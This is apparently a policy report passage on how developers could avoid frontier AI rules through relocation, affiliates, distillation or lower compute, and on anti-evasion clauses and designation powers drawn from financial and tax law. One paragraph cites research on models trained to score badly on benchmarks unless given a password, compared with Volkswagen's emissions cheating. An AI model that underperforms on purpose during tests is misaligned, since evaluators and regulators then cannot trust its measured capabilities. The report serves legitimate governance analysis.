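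Authorities can usually hold an importer responsible for a foreign toy. The AI Act also covers importers and distributors, but only for finished AI systems, not general-purpose models, according to Freshfields, a law firm. For models, the Act relies on an *authorised representative*, a person or company in the EU that a foreign provider must appoint in writing before it offers the model there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why.

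This gives the authorities someone in Europe to contact, but the provider pays any fines for breaking the model rules. Yew and colleagues note that some lawyers see the requirement as an attempt to stop developers from avoiding the Act by relocating. They think developers could still avoid it by distancing their models from the EU market.

Leaving the European market would rarely make sense for a large developer. If compliance costs $7 million a year, as guessed earlier, a company that keeps 20 cents of every dollar of sales needs only $35 million in annual European sales to cover it. Developers are more likely to delay releases, which costs much less than leaving.

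SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it trains and has no equivalent of the EU market test. The definition doesn't mention where the company or its chips are, so a French or Chinese company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations fits it. In practice, a California court would want some connection to the state, such as customers there, and the attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets.

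### What has moved so far

The best-known cases of AI products withheld from Europe had little to do with AI safety rules. In June 2024, Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features arrived the following spring. In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would not offer its next image-processing Llama models in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. It objected specifically to data protection law, which affected its plans to train on Europeans' posts. Both decisions came more than a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

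A government order led to the broadest withdrawal of an AI model so far. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department cited national security and included foreigners inside the United States. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented. The German broadcaster DW reported that the department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

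Restrictions on chips have led Chinese companies to train models abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres to access Nvidia chips that they couldn't buy for use in China. They rented capacity from foreign owners, which was legal because American controls restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use. Earlier that year, the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data and trained a model on rented servers there.

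Unlike most of the earlier cases, this is clearly migration, because the rule depended on where the chips were. But it was a trade and security rule. Moving the work would not have helped the developers avoid an AI safety law, because a model trained in Malaysia has the same compute total as one trained in Beijing.

Local companies have also begun hosting foreign open-weight models. Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek's R1 within two weeks of its release, and Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the American company Fireworks AI. The usual explanation is cost. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the spread of Chinese models abroad to low prices and improving capabilities. Hosting a model locally also keeps customers' data out of China.

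Manus, which developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's government banned the sale in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. 荣 (2026) says in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that the case pushed China to write clearer rules on exporting AI.

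### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to 荣, the technology behind a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the ten most capable models in the world

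This covers more than the American states' single threshold does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the second threshold, but it meets the third condition because it ranks in the top ten.

Whether a company needs a licence depends on how it delivers the model. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the central question is whether restricted technology leaves the country.

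| How a restricted model reaches a foreign user | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Website, app, programming interface (API) or online software service | Not covered |
| A light version that runs on the user's own device | Not covered |
| The developer's own cloud servers abroad | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| Published weights | Automatic licence to publish, and not covered once public |
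| Other deployment on servers abroad, such as a foreign customer's | Covered, with an ordinary licence |

This line suits the ministry's aim of keeping Chinese technology under Chinese control better than its aim of preventing misuse. A criminal abroad who uses a restricted model through an API to write malicious software never receives the technology, so there is no export. The developer can monitor such users and cut them off, which is a reason to treat access more lightly than a copy of the weights. But users can also distil a model through an API, as Anthropic says three Chinese companies did with Claude, so some of the technology can leave China without a licence. The American order to Anthropic closed that route by treating access as an export, but it also cut off every foreign customer.

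The treatment of published weights is harder to explain on safety grounds. A developer needs an ordinary licence to put a restricted model on one foreign customer's servers, but it can get an automatic licence to publish the weights for everyone. Publication puts the technology in the public domain, and the foreign customer can then run it too. A closed model such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, gets no such exemption. The draft therefore gives Chinese developers another reason to publish weights, although they would lose some revenue.

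The Manus route is much harder under these rules. The official notice, 商务部 (2026), requires companies to register before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control. This requirement has applied since October 16 and continues until a final list takes effect. Registration seems to be quick, at least for well-known companies. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites an account affiliated with state media as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22.

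The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed. This resembles Lancieri's prediction that competition over AI rules might push countries into clubs with shared interests.

### How American banks moved their swaps to London

A *swap* is a contract to exchange payments. In a common type, a company pays a bank a fixed rate of interest on an agreed sum, and the bank pays a variable rate in return. Other swaps work like insurance against a borrower's default. In 2008, losses on these insurance-like swaps ruined the American insurer AIG, which had traded them through its London office. US taxpayers funded a $182 billion bailout.

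The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required dealers to report swaps and to trade the most common ones on open electronic platforms. This threatened the large banks' fees, because customers could compare prices and new dealers could compete. The law also applied to foreign trading with a "direct and significant connection" to the US economy. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, had to decide what that phrase meant.

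Under the CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement* (2013), American trading rules generally applied to trades between an American bank's London affiliate and a foreign customer only if the US parent had guaranteed the affiliate's debts. Almost all such contracts had a guarantee at the time, so the rules seemed to cover nearly all of them. But under a footnote, only explicit promises of support counted as guarantees, according to *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, a Reuters investigation by Levinson (2015).

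The banks therefore deleted the guarantees. One derivatives lawyer estimated that the five largest had changed hundreds of thousands of contracts by mid-2014. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new version or find another bank. American banks' recorded volume in euro interest rate swaps traded between dealers fell from more than $1 trillion a month in January 2013 to $125 billion by August 2014. The banks were trading as much as before, but their London affiliates now counted as European banks in the data.

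The banks said they had little choice because European trading platforms were turning them away to avoid coming under CFTC regulation, and foreign customers were threatening to use other banks. This is plausible, but the change was still a case of migration, since the platforms and customers were also reacting to the American rules.

It is less clear whether the risk left the United States as well. The banks' lobby group argued that removing a guarantee reduces the risk to the American parent, which is true in law. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, replied in its *Cross Border Guarantee Fact Sheet* (2014) that parents would rescue their affiliates anyway, as they had in 2008. Customers who believed they had lost the parent's protection should have demanded better terms, but Levinson found that prices hardly changed. This suggests that customers either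 still expected the parent to pay or could not bargain for better terms.

The CFTC first responded by writing to the five banks for more information in July 2014, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. In June 2015 it proposed a new test for *margin*, the collateral that each side sets aside in case the other defaults. The test would cover any foreign affiliate, guaranteed or not, that no US banking supervisor oversaw and whose results the parent included in the group's accounts. But *Double standards*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, pointed out that the affiliates would still escape the rules on clearing, trading and reporting. That September, *Regulating Cross-Border Swaps Transactions of US Banking Affiliates* (2015), a statement by the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of independent finance experts, urged the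 CFTC to close the rest of the gap.

The CFTC never fully extended its rules to foreign subsidiaries without parent guarantees. It adopted the margin rule in 2016. In 2020 it replaced much of its 2013 guidance and extended some duties to large subsidiaries of this kind, but it left out those the Federal Reserve already supervised as part of a banking group. That exception covers most of the affiliates involved in the original dispute. The exception is defensible in that the Federal Reserve oversees the whole group's risks, but this oversight doesn't subject the group's London trades to American trading rules.

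### Market access, group control and downloadable weights

The banks could remove a guarantee by sending a form letter. Removing an affiliate from the group's accounts is much harder, because the parent would normally have to give up control and probably its share of the profits. A rule based on control is therefore harder to avoid than one based on a contract's wording or the address on it.

SB 53 already passes this test in part. Because it counts affiliates' revenue, a large Californian company couldn't get lighter duties by training its next model through a subsidiary in Singapore. Under the EU's rule, someone has to take responsibility for a model before offering it to Europeans, whichever company in the group trained it. The swaps rules might have worked better with a similar test, but many of the affiliates' customers were foreign, so the CFTC couldn't have stopped those trades by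 closing the American market to the affiliates.

Market access gives a regulator power over a developer that wants to keep selling. This works well when the model runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can block a country's users but loses their money if it does, and much less well when the weights can be downloaded. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence withheld the image-processing models from people living in the EU and companies based there, but a licence can't stop someone from getting a copy elsewhere.

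The Commission's 2025 guidelines deal with part of this problem. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the second company becomes the model's provider. It then has to document and perhaps test a model it didn't train, with no help from the developer.

Nobody takes on those duties if people download the model and run it themselves. A foreign developer that publishes weights without excluding the EU remains the provider, but it may have no European staff, sales or assets. The Commission could fine it and ask Hugging Face to remove the files, but copies would stay in circulation. Companies that host the model for paying customers are easier to reach, but the Act gives them no duties as model providers.

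## Anti-evasion clauses and substance-over-form tests

A regulator can amend its rules each time companies find a way around them, as the CFTC partly did with swaps, but this takes years. A legislature can instead write a more general provision in advance. An anti-evasion clause applies a rule to arrangements made to avoid it, and a substance-over-form test classifies an arrangement by its real effect rather than its legal form. American bank regulators once lost in court after trying to apply such a test without clear authority from Congress.

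### The nonbank banks

From 1970, the US law on companies that own banks defined a bank as an institution that both accepted deposits "that the depositor has a legal right to withdraw on demand" and made commercial loans. Congress had added the second condition largely for the sake of one trust company in Boston, but it applied to everyone. A company that wasn't allowed to own a bank could therefore buy one and stop either its commercial lending or its demand deposits.

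Sears, J.C. Penney, Merrill Lynch and many others acquired these "nonbank banks" in the 1980s. By 1987 there were more than 200, with over 200 applications pending. Most took ordinary deposits but made no commercial loans. Others offered NOW accounts, which worked like checking accounts except that the institution could demand notice before a withdrawal. Institutions hardly ever did so, but because they could, customers had no legal right to their money on demand.

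In 1984 the Federal Reserve widened both halves of the definition of a bank by regulation. Deposits would count if they were payable on demand "as a matter of practice", and commercial loans would include purchases of commercial paper and similar instruments. In *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both changes without dissent. It accepted that NOW accounts generally served the same purpose as checking accounts, but held that the statute's phrase "legal right" could not mean a practice. It also relied on the Federal Reserve's own decisions from the 1970s, which had not treated purchases of such instruments as commercial loans.

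The Federal Reserve had the power to make rules to "prevent evasions" of the Act, but the Court held that this let it police within the Act's boundaries, not change them. The Eleventh Circuit had earlier relied on the same power to rule that the Federal Reserve should have refused U.S. Trust permission for a nonbank bank in Florida, as a brief from the U.S. Department of Justice explains. It reversed itself in *Florida Dept. of Banking and Finance v. Board of Governors* when the case came back after *Dimension*.

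Congress then rewrote the definition in the *Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987*. Any institution with federal deposit insurance now counted as a bank, with some exceptions. So did any institution that made commercial loans and took deposits that customers could withdraw "by check or similar means". Companies that already owned nonbank banks could keep them, but the banks' assets could grow by no more than 7% a year. One of the exceptions, for industrial loan companies, left a large gap in the new definition. These companies had begun as small lenders to factory workers, but their assets grew from about $4 billion in 1987 to more than $140 billion in 2004.

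The same Act contains a small example of the authority the Federal Reserve had lacked. Congress exempted one savings bank owned by Great Western Financial, but the exemption would end if the group moved deposits into that bank "directly or indirectly by any device whatsoever" with the effect of materially reducing its insurance premiums. Under this wording, a regulator has to show the transfer's effect but not the company's motive.

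If California's attorney general argued that a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations was the functional equivalent of a frontier model, they would be in the Federal Reserve's position in 1986, because the definition in SB 53 is just as specific. A federal AI regulator might have an even harder time making such an argument, since in 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Regulators need statutory wording that lets them look past form, and finance and tax law offer several versions.

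### The accounting control test

Accountants have to decide which companies belong in a group's accounts. A parent that owns most of a company's voting shares normally controls it, but a bank could run a conduit without owning any. The international standard IFRS 10, which the EU adopted in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012), therefore looks beyond shares. An investor controls another entity if it has all of the following:

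- "power over the investee", meaning a current ability to direct the activities that most affect its results
- "exposure, or rights, to variable returns", meaning gains or losses that depend on those results
- "the ability to use its power" to affect the returns it receives

The investor has to make this assessment itself, considering "all facts and circumstances", and repeat it when they change. Its auditor then checks the result. If voting rights in the entity cover only administrative tasks, the investor must also consider which risks the entity was designed to pass on and whether the investor bears any of them.

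The standard deliberately contains no percentage. The International Accounting Standards Board's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011) explains that companies had sometimes applied the older rules by asking whether an investor held a majority of the risks, and that such "bright line" tests created "structuring opportunities". For example, a bank could sell just enough of the risk to keep 49%. The board acknowledged that counting only legal or contractual rights to direct an entity would require less judgement, but rejected this option because investors could then ignore entities they controlled in other ways.

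When a similar change to US accounting rules took effect in January 2010, Citigroup alone added about $137 billion of assets to its balance sheet. The IASB concluded in a 2022 review that IFRS 10 was working as intended, though it is less neutral about its own standard than an outside reviewer would be.

The test has limits that matter for AI. If several investors can direct a company only by acting together, none of them controls it, so the laboratory with five 15% investors would probably stay outside all of their groups. The IASB also decided that a risk to the investor's reputation is not enough for control. A bank doesn't have to include a fund in its accounts just because it would rescue the fund to protect its own reputation.

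### Support beyond the contract

Bank supervisors deal with such rescues separately. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree international standards, requires banks to treat a securitisation according to its "economic substance rather than its legal form". Its *Securitisation* (2019) defines *implicit support* as support a bank gives "in excess of its predetermined contractual obligation".

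Under *Implicit Support* (2008), part of the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook, a bank that gives investors in its securitisation more than it owes them must hold at least as much capital as if it had never securitised the loans, and must disclose the support publicly. IFLR's *Securitisation and the EBA's implicit support rules* describes the same minimum capital requirement in Europe. The supervisor needs evidence that the bank made the payment, but doesn't have to show why. If a bank securitised $1 billion of ordinary loans and later gave the investors $5 million it didn't owe them, an 8% requirement would make it hold $80 million of capital against the loans again.

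This rule applies only after a bank has paid. *Step-in risk* is the risk that it will pay. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision first issued guidelines on this risk in 2017, and the current version, *Step-in risk* (2026), lists eleven indicators that banks use to assess their connected entities. One is whether investors accept a lower return than the entity's risks would justify, which suggests that they expect the bank to rescue it. Others include the use of the bank's brand and past rescues. The bank makes the first assessment and chooses a response, and the supervisor can challenge both.

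If an entity "appears to have been designed to specifically avoid regulatory consolidation", there is a strong presumption that the bank should include it when calculating its capital. There is no automatic capital charge, but the supervisor can impose a punitive one after a rescue.

There is little evidence on how well the guidelines work. *Step-in risk* (2021), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that the committee expected countries to implement them by 2020. In March 2020, Goldman Sachs and BNY Mellon bought assets from their own money market funds to help the funds meet withdrawals. The risk remained, although supervisors may have been better prepared for it.

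### Dodd-Frank's anti-evasion provisions

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC the kind of power that the Federal Reserve had lacked in *Dimension*, the power to widen statutory definitions. Section 721(c) required the agency to further define terms such as "swap" and "swap dealer" to include transactions and entities "structured to evade" the new law. Under the agency's 2012 rule, a contract counts as a swap if someone "willfully structured" it to evade the swaps rules, and its form, label and paperwork don't decide the question. A companion rule covers wilful evasion through activities abroad.

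This standard is hard for the CFTC to meet because "willfully" requires it to prove intent. The agency also accepted that companies structure deals for legitimate business reasons, and that considering or even avoiding the cost of regulation does not by itself make a reason illegitimate. The CFTC doesn't appear to have charged any bank with evasion for deleting its guarantees of London affiliates.

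Its best-known case is much more blatant. In 2023 the CFTC, relying heavily on internal messages from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, accused the company of helping American customers hide their location and trade through shell companies. Binance agreed that year to pay $2.7 billion to settle the agency's whole case, which included other charges besides evasion.

The Volcker rule, another part of Dodd-Frank, restricts banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds. Its anti-evasion provision is easier to use. A regulator needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a bank has acted in a way that "functions as an evasion". It must then give the bank notice and a hearing, and order it to end the activity. "Functions" refers to effect, so the bank's intentions matter less. Regulators have made little visible use of this power. The Federal Reserve fined Deutsche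 Bank $19.7 million under the Volcker rule in 2017, but the fine was for weak compliance systems. The provision may still deter banks, though this is hard to measure.

### Economic substance in tax law

Tax authorities have the longest experience with this problem. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court considered a company that existed for six days, only so that its owner could receive shares at a lower tax rate. The arrangement fit the statute's wording, but the Court disregarded the company because it had no business purpose.

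Courts later disagreed about whether a transaction needed a real economic effect, a real purpose, or both. In 1992 the computer maker Compaq bought and resold nearly $900 million of Royal Dutch shares within about an hour, gaining tax benefits. The Tax Court found that the trades had no economic substance, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2001.

Congress settled the question in 2010 by requiring both. Under section 7701(o) of the tax code, a transaction must change the taxpayer's position "in a meaningful way" apart from its federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer must have "a substantial purpose" apart from them. The taxpayer normally has to prove it is entitled to the tax benefit. If it fails, it owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if it didn't disclose the relevant facts, and good faith is no defence. The government has won many large cases under the doctrine,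 but the outcome is hard to predict when a deal has some commercial value and a large tax benefit, as most clever tax planning does.

### What AI laws contain

None of the AI laws discussed so far appears to have a general anti-evasion clause. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output for use in the EU, and Recital 22 gives preventing "circumvention" as one reason. Recitals explain a law but don't create duties by themselves. EU courts also have a general doctrine against abuse of rights, which might apply if a company artificially met the conditions for an exemption.

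The EU's Digital Markets Act has a stronger provision. Article 13 forbids large platforms to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services to get below that law's numerical thresholds. The AI Act has no equivalent for training runs, although the Commission's power to designate models makes one less necessary.

California's SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but does not explicitly combine their compute. The vetoed SB 1047 went further and would have required courts to disregard the separation between affiliated companies if they had arranged their structure to avoid liability and that structure would obstruct the recovery of penalties or compensation.

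An earlier draft of SB 1047, which *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* quotes, also had a substance test for models. It covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This would have included highly efficient models and distilled ones. But the comparison would have stayed fixed at 2024 performance while training became cheaper, so the test would have reached smaller developers every year. Legislators dropped it before passing the bill.

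In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew and colleagues study what they call "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law, defeats its intent and saves the company money. They sort possible responses to the AI Act into three tiers:

| Tier | What the company tries to do | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Stay outside the Act altogether | Add a human who passes on the AI's advice, so that the system seems less autonomous; wrap the AI in ordinary rule-based software |
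| Exemptions | Qualify for an exception | Describe commercial work as scientific research; release a model under a restrictive "open" licence |
| Categories | Get into a group with lighter duties | Sell a system for schools as a general-purpose model; choose flattering benchmarks; keep training compute low |

One precedent Yew and colleagues cite comes from farming. When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that were not legally "genetically modified".

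Capability tests could also be evaded if they replaced compute thresholds. Yew and colleagues cite researchers who trained models to score badly on a benchmark unless the prompt contained a password. Volkswagen similarly used software that reduced its cars' emissions only during tests. A substance test for AI would therefore need independent testers with good access to the model. Yew and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, technical standards for counting compute, and risk assessments by independent third parties, but they don't propose a general anti-evasion clause.

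### An illustrative clause

A clause for a law like SB 53, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, could have three parts:

> *Aggregation.* A developer must count all the operations that it, its affiliates and anyone working with them under a common plan use to produce a model's weights, including any weights from which training starts. *Derived models.* If a developer deliberately trains a model on the outputs of a covered model, directly or through other models, and the new model performs nearly as well as the covered one on tests published by the regulator, the law presumes that the new model is also covered. The developer can rebut this by showing that the new model lacks the covered model's dangerous capabilities. *Purpose.* If a model is about as capable as covered models, and a main purpose of an arrangement is to keep it outside this law, the regulator can treat the model as covered.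 The developer has a defence if it shows that, without this law, it would have made substantially the same arrangement for ordinary business reasons.

Motive matters only in the purpose test. The regulator has to prove the purpose, and the developer then has to prove the defence. In effect, this determines whether the case is migration or drift. The purpose test also applies only to capable models, because a developer that responds to the law by building a weaker model has not evaded it.

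The aggregation rule would also cover a developer that enlarges its affiliate's trained model instead of training a new one from scratch. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that enlarging a model this way saves 20–76% of the compute, so even the combined total may understate what the model can do.

| Example | Under SB 53 | With the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company trains a teacher with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations for internal use and sells a student trained with 4 × 10²⁵ | The company is a frontier developer, but owes no transparency report for the student | Covered if the student performs nearly as well as the teacher, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
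| One subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵, and another continues the training with 6 × 10²⁵ | Probably not covered | Covered, because the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| An independent laboratory trains an efficient model from scratch with 3 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Not covered |

Whether the student is covered depends on what "nearly as well" means. DeepSeek's R1 was too small to be a covered teacher, but its students show how a rule requiring at least 90% of the teacher's score would work. On AIME, the harder mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter student reached 91% of R1's score and would be covered, while the 70-billion-parameter student reached 88% and would not. On the easier test, even the 7-billion-parameter student reached 95%. A regulator would do better to use several tests related to the harms the law addresses, such as hacking.

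The two subsidiaries are the easiest case. The regulator needs records of who owns them and how much compute each used, and the parent's reasons don't matter. "Common plan" extends the rule to companies that agree to split a training run but have no common owner. It shouldn't cover Cursor and Moonshot just because Cursor built on weights that Moonshot had published, though a court would want to examine their commercial partnership.

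The independent laboratory stays outside the law. It had no covered teacher model and no partner, and it would easily prove an ordinary business reason for using 3 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, which saved about $97 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. Its model could still be as dangerous as the others. An anti-evasion clause can't fix this, because the laboratory didn't evade anything and the threshold is too high for a model that efficient.

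### Objections to the clause

The most serious objection is that purpose is very hard to prove when every developer wants to save compute. One possible test, suggested by the economic substance doctrine, is whether the arrangement would still make sense if compliance cost nothing. Conduits fail this test because they depended on their capital exemption, but distillation would still make sense, since it saves far more on compute than on compliance.

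On current evidence, the purpose test would rarely apply. It would mainly catch choices with no explanation other than evasion, such as dividing a general model into four specialised ones that work worse together, or moving the last stage of training to a friendly company at extra cost. The regulator would probably still need internal documents, as the CFTC had in its case against Binance. This seems a good reason to rely mostly on the aggregation rule and the presumption, and to keep the purpose test as a backup.

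Vague rules can also discourage law-abiding small developers. A large company can pay lawyers to work out what "nearly as well" means, while a startup might avoid distillation altogether. Yew and colleagues add that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation, and cheaper training methods could be an example. The legislature could limit the damage by applying the presumption and the purpose test only to models trained with more than, say, 10²⁵ operations, including the compute behind any starting weights. A run of that size costs about $14 million, so this threshold would spare most startups, hobbyists and university groups. However, a small model distilled from a very capable one would remain exempt.

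Developers could also ask for a ruling in advance, as taxpayers can. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision encourages banks to consult their supervisors when they are unsure how to classify a transaction. For AI, this would require an office with enough technical staff to answer before the model is out of date.

The last objection is about fair notice. In the United States, a government generally can't punish a company under a rule that didn't make clear what it prohibited. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's action against two broadcasters for this reason. The objection is strong against immediate fines but much weaker against an order to comply from now on. The clause could follow the Volcker rule, under which the regulator gives notice, holds a hearing and then issues an order. A developer that disclosed its arrangement would pay a penalty only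 if it ignored the order, while one that hid the teacher model or falsified its compute records could be fined at once.

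## Activity rules and powers to designate

An anti-evasion clause doesn't cover a laboratory that trains a dangerous model cheaply and isn't trying to avoid any law. To cover it, legislators could regulate the laboratory's activities or let a regulator designate it individually.

An activity-based rule applies to anyone who does a certain thing. For example, the US Truth in Lending Act requires any company that regularly lends to consumers to state the cost of the loan in a standard way, so a lender can't escape the rule by giving up its bank charter. But the Act regulates individual loans, and AIG was dangerous because it was so large and so many other firms depended on it. Designation suits that kind of danger better, because the regulator examines a particular firm or model and decides whether to impose a set of duties on it.

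### The Oversight Council's power over nonbanks

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and most of its other voting members head federal financial regulators. The Council can put a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision on either of two grounds. One is that the company's "material financial distress" could threaten US financial stability. The other is that its size, connections or mix of activities could. As the Council's notice in the Federal Register (2026) explains, a designation needs two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary. The company must then meet federal requirements on capital, borrowing, liquidity and risk management, which *The Last SIFI* describes as more onerous than the usual rules for nonbanks. ("SIFI" stands for systemically important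 financial institution.)

Under its 2012 guidance, the Council reviewed companies in three stages. It first looked for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also exceeded at least one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It then studied those of most concern, using public information and regulators' records. In the last stage, it asked the company itself for information. If the Council proposed a designation, the company could request a hearing before the final vote and could sue afterwards. The Council used the first-stage thresholds only to select companies for study, and Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute in the same way.

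The Council designated four companies:

| Company | Designated | Removed | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

MetLife, a life insurer, reached the third stage in July 2013, and the Council designated it 17 months later. MetLife sued, and a federal district judge found the decision "arbitrary and capricious", a common ground for setting aside an agency's action. The Council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed distress and asked what damage would follow. The judge held that the Council couldn't depart from its own guidance without explaining why, and that it had to consider what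 designation would cost MetLife, which it had declined to do. The Council appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018.

There was a reasonable case for assuming distress, since few people in 2006 would have predicted AIG's. But the Council did not assume it consistently. The House Financial Services Committee (2017), whose majority opposed the designation power, found that the Council had analysed vulnerability for some companies it declined to designate but not for all those it designated.

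GE Capital and AIG were released from designation partly because they had become less dangerous to the financial system. GE announced in 2015 that it would sell most of GE Capital. AIG had also sold businesses, and other firms' exposure to it had fallen substantially since 2013, according to FSOC's *Views of Financial Stability Oversight Council Members*. Prudential had not shrunk in the same way, and its release was more controversial. *The Last SIFI* calls the release "unwise and illegal" in its full title.

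### The policy in 2026

The Council has rewritten its approach with each change of party in the White House since 2017. Its 2019 guidance put activities first. The Council would ask existing regulators to deal with a risky practice, and would consider designating a company only if that failed. Before designating a company, it would also compare the costs and benefits and assess how likely the company was to get into distress. The 2023 guidance dropped all three steps. The U.S. Treasury announced that the Council voted unanimously in March 2026 to propose bringing them back.

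The 2026 proposal also defines a threat more narrowly. The 2023 standard covered any event that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy, while the proposal would require an impairment bad enough to do "severe damage" to the economy as a whole. Before designating a company, the Council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat.

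The Council was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). In September it approved a budget and some minutes, but Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on the guidance. The 2023 version therefore seems to remain in force, though the Council is unlikely to use it after voting unanimously to replace it.

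The Council also did not use the power when its guidance was more favourable. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general who oversee the financial regulators, found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had selected no company for designation.

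The activities-first approach is limited because the Council's formal recommendations to other regulators aren't binding. It also depends on some regulator having authority over the activity, and a lot of shadow banking grew where no regulator had that authority. The 2019 guidance gave the lack of such a regulator as an example of when the Council might still designate a company.

### What designation cost

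The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the power to designate, cites a Financial Times report that AIG would save $150 million a year in compliance costs after its release from designation. That is about twenty times the $7 million assumed earlier for a large AI developer. Savings that large give a company good reason to go to court, so the regulator has to prepare every decision for review by a judge.

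The cost also gave companies a reason to shrink or sell risky businesses, which is what a designation power should encourage. An AI developer might similarly remove a model's hacking ability to escape a designation.

The designations didn't last, though. Prudential's lasted longest, about five years, before the Council voted to end it. The Council could reverse its own designations as its members changed, without a new law from Congress. The Council's slow pace would be an even bigger problem for AI. If a regulator took 17 months to designate a model, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

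### The European Commission's power

The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what it has to consider when it decides whether the model matches the most advanced ones:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or estimates of the cost, time or energy used
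- the model's inputs and outputs, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

The Annex doesn't set weights for its criteria. The Commission can therefore designate an efficient model based on strong test results, even if its parameter count and compute are modest, but the outcome is also harder to predict. A cheap writing assistant could have 10,000 business customers without being able to help anyone build a weapon, so the Commission would be unwise to rely on reach alone.

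A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new reasons. Unlike the American Council's proposed guidance, the Act doesn't require a separate cost-benefit analysis for each model, but a provider could still challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any designation under this power. A strong open-weight model just below the threshold would be an obvious candidate, since anyone can test it. For a closed model, the Commission would probably have to request information or access, and its evaluation unit has only a few dozen people. The power may influence developers who expect the Commission to use it, though the American example suggests that this effect fades if the regulator never uses it.

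### Regulating companies that spend the most

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer a sample clause for rules that apply to companies instead of models. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and they leave open what duties the clause should trigger.

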